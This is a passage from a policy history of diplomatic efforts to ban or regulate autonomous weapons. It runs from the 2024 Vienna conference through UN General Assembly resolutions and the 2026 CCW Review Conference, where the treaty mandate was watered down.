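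Expert panels followed. The organisers' outline, *Humanity at the Crossroads* (2024), describes one on what happens when sensors and algorithms process people as data, including the effects of biased data sets. Another considered the risk of an arms race, the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups, and lessons from civilian uses of AI. The Austrian Foreign Ministry (2024) scheduled two second-day sessions for statements by governments and other participants.

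Article 36 took part in both the panels and the statements. Its *Vienna Conference* reports that Moyes presented his two requirements for human control (understanding and limits on use) to an expert panel. At a side event, he added that national weapon reviews would help states apply a treaty but were not adequate on their own. This also answered governments that saw such reviews as an alternative to a treaty.

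In *Remarks to Vienna conference on autonomous weapons and the challenge of regulation*, Minor (2024) asked willing states to take concrete steps towards negotiations in an inclusive forum "where progress cannot be blocked by a highly militarised minority". She did not name the forum. She also asked governments that had spoken about ethics and bias to accept that both concerns were reasons to ban systems that target people.

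The chair of the CCW's expert group also spoke in Vienna and, unlike some participants, did not want an alternative to the CCW. In the Government of the Netherlands' *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, he said he hoped such initiatives would "boost and stimulate" the group's work.

### The Chair's summary

Alexander Kmentt, Austria's disarmament director, announced before the Vienna conference that there would be no negotiated outcome, according to VCDNP's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Austria wrote the conference summary itself and stated that it was "without prejudice to the positions" of anyone else. No delegation could block the summary, but attending the conference did not commit a government to any of it. States that agreed with the summary could associate themselves with it afterwards.

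The full text appears in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the Secretary-General's report on governments' views. Austria found "strong convergence" on banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law or are ethically unacceptable, and on regulating the rest. It listed points from the panels that it considered central to future rules, including that people cannot control a system they do not adequately understand or cannot limit to a specific context, so its use would not be lawful. Moyes had told his panel something very similar, though Austria was already arguing along the same lines.

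The summary is less definite about Article 36's most important proposed ban, on targeting people. The version in the UN report describes targeting people as "a most pressing ethical issue", which Article 36 quoted as "the most pressing". Austria did not propose this ban in the summary, but it did in its own submission to the Secretary-General.

At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria affirmed a "strong commitment" to work urgently for "an international legal instrument". It cited the joint appeal by the Secretary-General and the ICRC's president to conclude negotiations by 2026, but did not invite governments to begin them. Austria asked governments only to send their views to the Secretary-General and endorse the summary, whereas Canada had ended the 1996 Ottawa conference by setting a deadline for a treaty.

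Few did so at first. Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024) came out two days after the conference, but the UN report lists only 20 states as associated with the summary "thus far", including Austria:

- from Europe and the Caucasus, Albania, Armenia, Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Georgia, Hungary, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Moldova and San Marino;
- from Africa, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Madagascar and Malawi;
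- from Latin America, Chile, Costa Rica and Peru;
- from Asia and the Pacific, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Sri Lanka.

None of the main military powers is on the list. Of the five governments that had hosted the earlier conferences, only Costa Rica is.

The low number is weak evidence of opposition. The report included only views that arrived by 25 May, less than four weeks after the conference, and many governments that wanted a treaty submitted their own views. The 22 Ibero-American countries, for example, submitted their summit communiqué, so the wording from Belén reached the Secretary-General with support from slightly more governments than the Vienna summary had.

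The Belén conference produced a firmer agreement than the Vienna conference, although Vienna drew far more states from far more regions. The participants in Belén already shared a position and adopted a text in their own names, while the United States, Russia and France only observed. Negotiating a text in Vienna would have required agreement from governments that had been resisting a treaty in Geneva, and the result might have been as vague as the 70-state statement. Austria avoided this by writing the text alone, so it learned little about which of the 144 states would join negotiations.

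Schallenberg hoped for a "spirit of Vienna" that would start a process, and Article 36 urged states to move on to negotiations. Austria directed the follow-up to the General Assembly by sending its summary to the Secretary-General.

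## General Assembly resolutions and the Geneva decision of November 2026

Austria raised the issue of autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly before it hosted the Vienna conference. All 193 UN members have a vote there and none has a veto, so a single state can't block a decision as it can in the CCW. But a resolution opens treaty talks only if its text convenes them, as the Assembly's 2016 resolution on nuclear weapons did. None of the four texts on autonomous weapons that states have voted on since 2023 does this.

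### Resolution 78/241

The First Committee, which votes on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does, approved the first text on 1 November 2023. The Assembly postponed its vote so that its budget committee could discuss the cost, according to UN Press's *General Assembly Adopts 56 First Committee Texts*. It adopted the text as resolution 78/241 on 22 December.

In the preamble, the Assembly affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons and names the risks of an arms race and of armed groups acquiring them. It also accepts that new technologies could help to protect civilians "in certain circumstances", and it praises the CCW expert group's "ongoing and valuable work". Four operative paragraphs follow:

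1. The Assembly stresses an "urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise, "in particular through" the CCW's expert group.
2. It asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, including on the role of humans in the use of force, and to report to its next session.
3. It asks him to invite views from international and regional organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, and to annex them to the report.
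4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the next session.

The United Nations text neither mandates negotiations nor mentions a treaty. Its fourth paragraph probably mattered most, because it gave states an occasion to return to the subject in a body where no single state could block them.

Russia seems to have seen this too. The committee voted on the operative paragraphs one by one, and no state opposed the request for governments' views. Russia, Belarus and Mali voted against only the third and fourth paragraphs, which dealt with outside contributions and the agenda.

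### What the opponents said

The official record, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), includes many governments' explanations of their votes. Russia said the draft was meant to move the subject to the UN and would undermine the expert group, which it called "the only and best forum". It also found the text one-sided, saying autonomous weapons could work more efficiently than human operators and make errors less likely. But Russia opposed any legally binding instrument, so a different forum would not have won its support for a treaty.

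The states that abstained had narrower complaints. China also feared that talks in the Assembly would harm the CCW's work, and it objected that the drafters had sometimes left out the word "lethal". It said it would support a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right", once states had agreed on definitions. Iran thought that human rights did not belong in the text and disliked the reference to a conference that had excluded some states. Türkiye saw a risk of a competing process, and argued that existing law was sufficient and that a treaty without an agreed definition might be abused.

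Several of the 164 governments that voted for the resolution in committee agreed with its opponents that the CCW was the right forum, and some did not support negotiating a treaty yet. The United States welcomed the planned report as a contribution to the expert group but rejected any "parallel process" and said the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument. Australia took almost the same position. Japan, Poland and South Korea also insisted on the CCW.

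The same record suggests that a freestanding process could face objections from some states. The committee also voted that day on resolutions supporting the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Egypt abstained on both, partly because states had concluded those treaties outside the UN. Pakistan abstained on the cluster munitions text and said that, as a matter of principle, it did not support important arms treaties made outside the UN framework. Brazil also abstained on that text because it believed a parallel process had been at odds with strengthening the CCW.

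All three voted for the autonomous weapons resolution, and Egypt and Pakistan said they wanted new prohibitions. Such governments might not take part in a process outside the UN. This is a reason to negotiate in the General Assembly, which Article 36 singled out in 2024, rather than in the freestanding process it had preferred in January 2022.

### The report and the consultations

Secretary-General António Guterres delivered his report in 2024. The Assembly welcomed the "high number of submissions" and found in them a "broadly shared view" that the world had to address the problem with the utmost urgency. Guterres wanted a treaty by 2026.

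The General Assembly responded to the Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026 with resolution 79/62, adopted on 2 December 2024. Its preamble notes his "repeated calls" to "urgently conclude negotiations" of a binding instrument but omits the deadline, and the resolution does not convene negotiations. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), a small number of states, notably the United States, had vigorously opposed a negotiating mandate. A majority could have outvoted them, so the sponsors evidently preferred broad support to a stronger text.

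The Assembly instead called two days of informal consultations in New York, open to all states and to civil society. To avoid competing with the expert group in Geneva, it asked that the consultations be "in full complementarity" with the group's work and, if possible, follow one of its meetings. It also invited the group's chair to brief the participants and urged the group to finish its work by the end of 2025. Stop Killer Robots called this a "modest approach".

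Despite this caution, the resolution lost some earlier supporters. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the 15 states that abstained. They included India, which had voted against the 2023 text, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, which had voted for it. All six except Romania have since announced that they are leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, so the same security concerns may explain their abstentions.

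The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need* reports that 96 states took part and calls the consultations the first international meeting at the UN in New York specifically on autonomous weapons. The programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) began with the expert group's chair and the Secretary-General's report, followed by sessions on law, humanitarian effects, security, technology and ethics.

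The Assembly had asked participants only to deepen their understanding of the issues, so the consultations could not lead directly to negotiations. On the first day, Australia delivered the 21-state statement opposing a process outside the expert group. Attendance was well below the 144 states that Austria reported in Vienna.

### Back to the CCW

In resolution 80/57, adopted on 1 December 2025, the Assembly left the next step to the CCW talks in Geneva. It asked CCW members to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and it encouraged "further exchanges" without scheduling any.

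Two changes in the preamble of the 2025 General Assembly resolution show how far its sponsors had moved since 2024. The 2024 resolution reaffirmed the Assembly's role in international peace and security and its near-universal membership, but the 2025 resolution does not. The 2025 text also describes Guterres as calling on states to "commence" negotiations rather than urgently conclude them, and adds his remark that the CCW's work was "moving in the right direction". Stop Killer Robots (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not reflect most states' wish to start negotiating.

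The fourth text went further on negotiations but kept them in the CCW. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Five states, including the United States, voted against the text, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States had already opposed a related resolution on military AI in 2025, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to UN Press.

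The table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. Where it lists only votes in favour, the figure comes from Stop Killer Robots.

| Text | First Committee | Full Assembly | States against | Main step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (78/241) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia; Niger in committee only | Report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 (79/62) | 161 in favour | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Two days of consultations |
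| 2025 (80/57) | 156 in favour | 164–6–7 | Six states | CCW to complete the elements |
| 2026 (draft) | 163–5–9 | Unclear | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | CCW to advance to negotiations |

The full Assembly had begun voting on international security texts by 4 December 2026, when CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026) reported that it had adopted a Chinese resolution. It is unclear whether the Assembly has voted on the autonomous weapons text.

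While the vote totals held steady over four years, the sponsors gave up the Assembly's separate role in exchange for firmer language on negotiations. This left the decision to a body in which Russia and the United States each have a veto. The 2026 text also refers only to "an instrument", which need not be binding.

### The Review Conference

The CCW's members took up the question less than three weeks later, at the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. They could draw on a text defining the weapons, which the expert group had produced at its final session. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (New Vision, 2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced on 5 September that 128 countries had agreed on the text.

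On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a mandate to negotiate. Under it, states would meet for 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, and complete a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries from different regions had wanted 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027. Stop Killer Robots also asked for a one-year deadline, and urged states to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol. Belgium warned that failure would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW.

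The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over procedure. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said Russia had blocked the opening session over the European Union's speaking rights (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). He said states never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week.

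Support for a treaty was nevertheless broad. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had published a statement headed *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, also puts the number at around 100 of the 128 CCW members and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

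Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to Schialer's proposal behind closed doors:

1. By Thursday evening, square brackets marked all the operative parts as disputed. Delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". Another heavily qualified sentence suggested that the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law.
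2. On Friday afternoon, a new version provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone seemed to know what this was, since the CCW is itself a framework for protocols.
3. During the night this became an ordinary protocol. Delegations then weakened it to an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions, though they still presumed that it would be a protocol. The next version dropped the presumption.
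4. At about two on Saturday morning, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text, but does not say which of them proposed the changes on Thursday. He attributes the final two changes to Russia, which reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Rauf also says Russia insisted on removing the prohibitions and restrictions, and Reuters attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition. The accounts of Russia's role are fairly consistent, but the American role on the last night is much less clear.

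In theory, each of the roughly 100 supporters of binding rules had the same veto as Russia and could have rejected the final wording, as Stop Killer Robots had urged before the conference. But a refusal would have left the expert group without a new mandate, ending the process they wanted with little loss to Russia. A government content with no treaty can wait for the others to lower their demands, as they did several times in one night in Geneva.

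### What states agreed

Under the new mandate, states are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They have not decided whether it will be binding, and any member can still block its adoption.

The wording is slightly stronger than in earlier mandates. In 2021 the expert group was to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 the elements of an instrument, but now states are to draft the instrument itself. A diplomat who attended the conference told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate". The text does allow for this, but a government that refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in 2026 has given little reason to expect that it will consent to a binding protocol in 2028.

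In a video message, Guterres had asked the conference to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The final text did not use the verb "negotiate" or include the restrictions, and its timetable runs two years past his deadline. The result closely matches what Article 36 forecast in September 2025.

Campaigners blamed the consensus rule as well as the states that used it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the outcome "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, said delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thought the outcome raised doubts about whether the negotiating framework was viable.

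Rauf and Løvold agreed about the failure but not about when states should leave the CCW. Rauf told Deen that the governments most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to seek them outside the CCW if it remained blocked. But he thought that a process like the one on cluster munitions would depend on what the CCW produced in 2027 and 2028, and on whether those governments had the political will to act. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to go elsewhere now, though he named no government that had offered to host the talks. The General Assembly could convene them by vote, but the text its First Committee approved in October leaves that step to the CCW.
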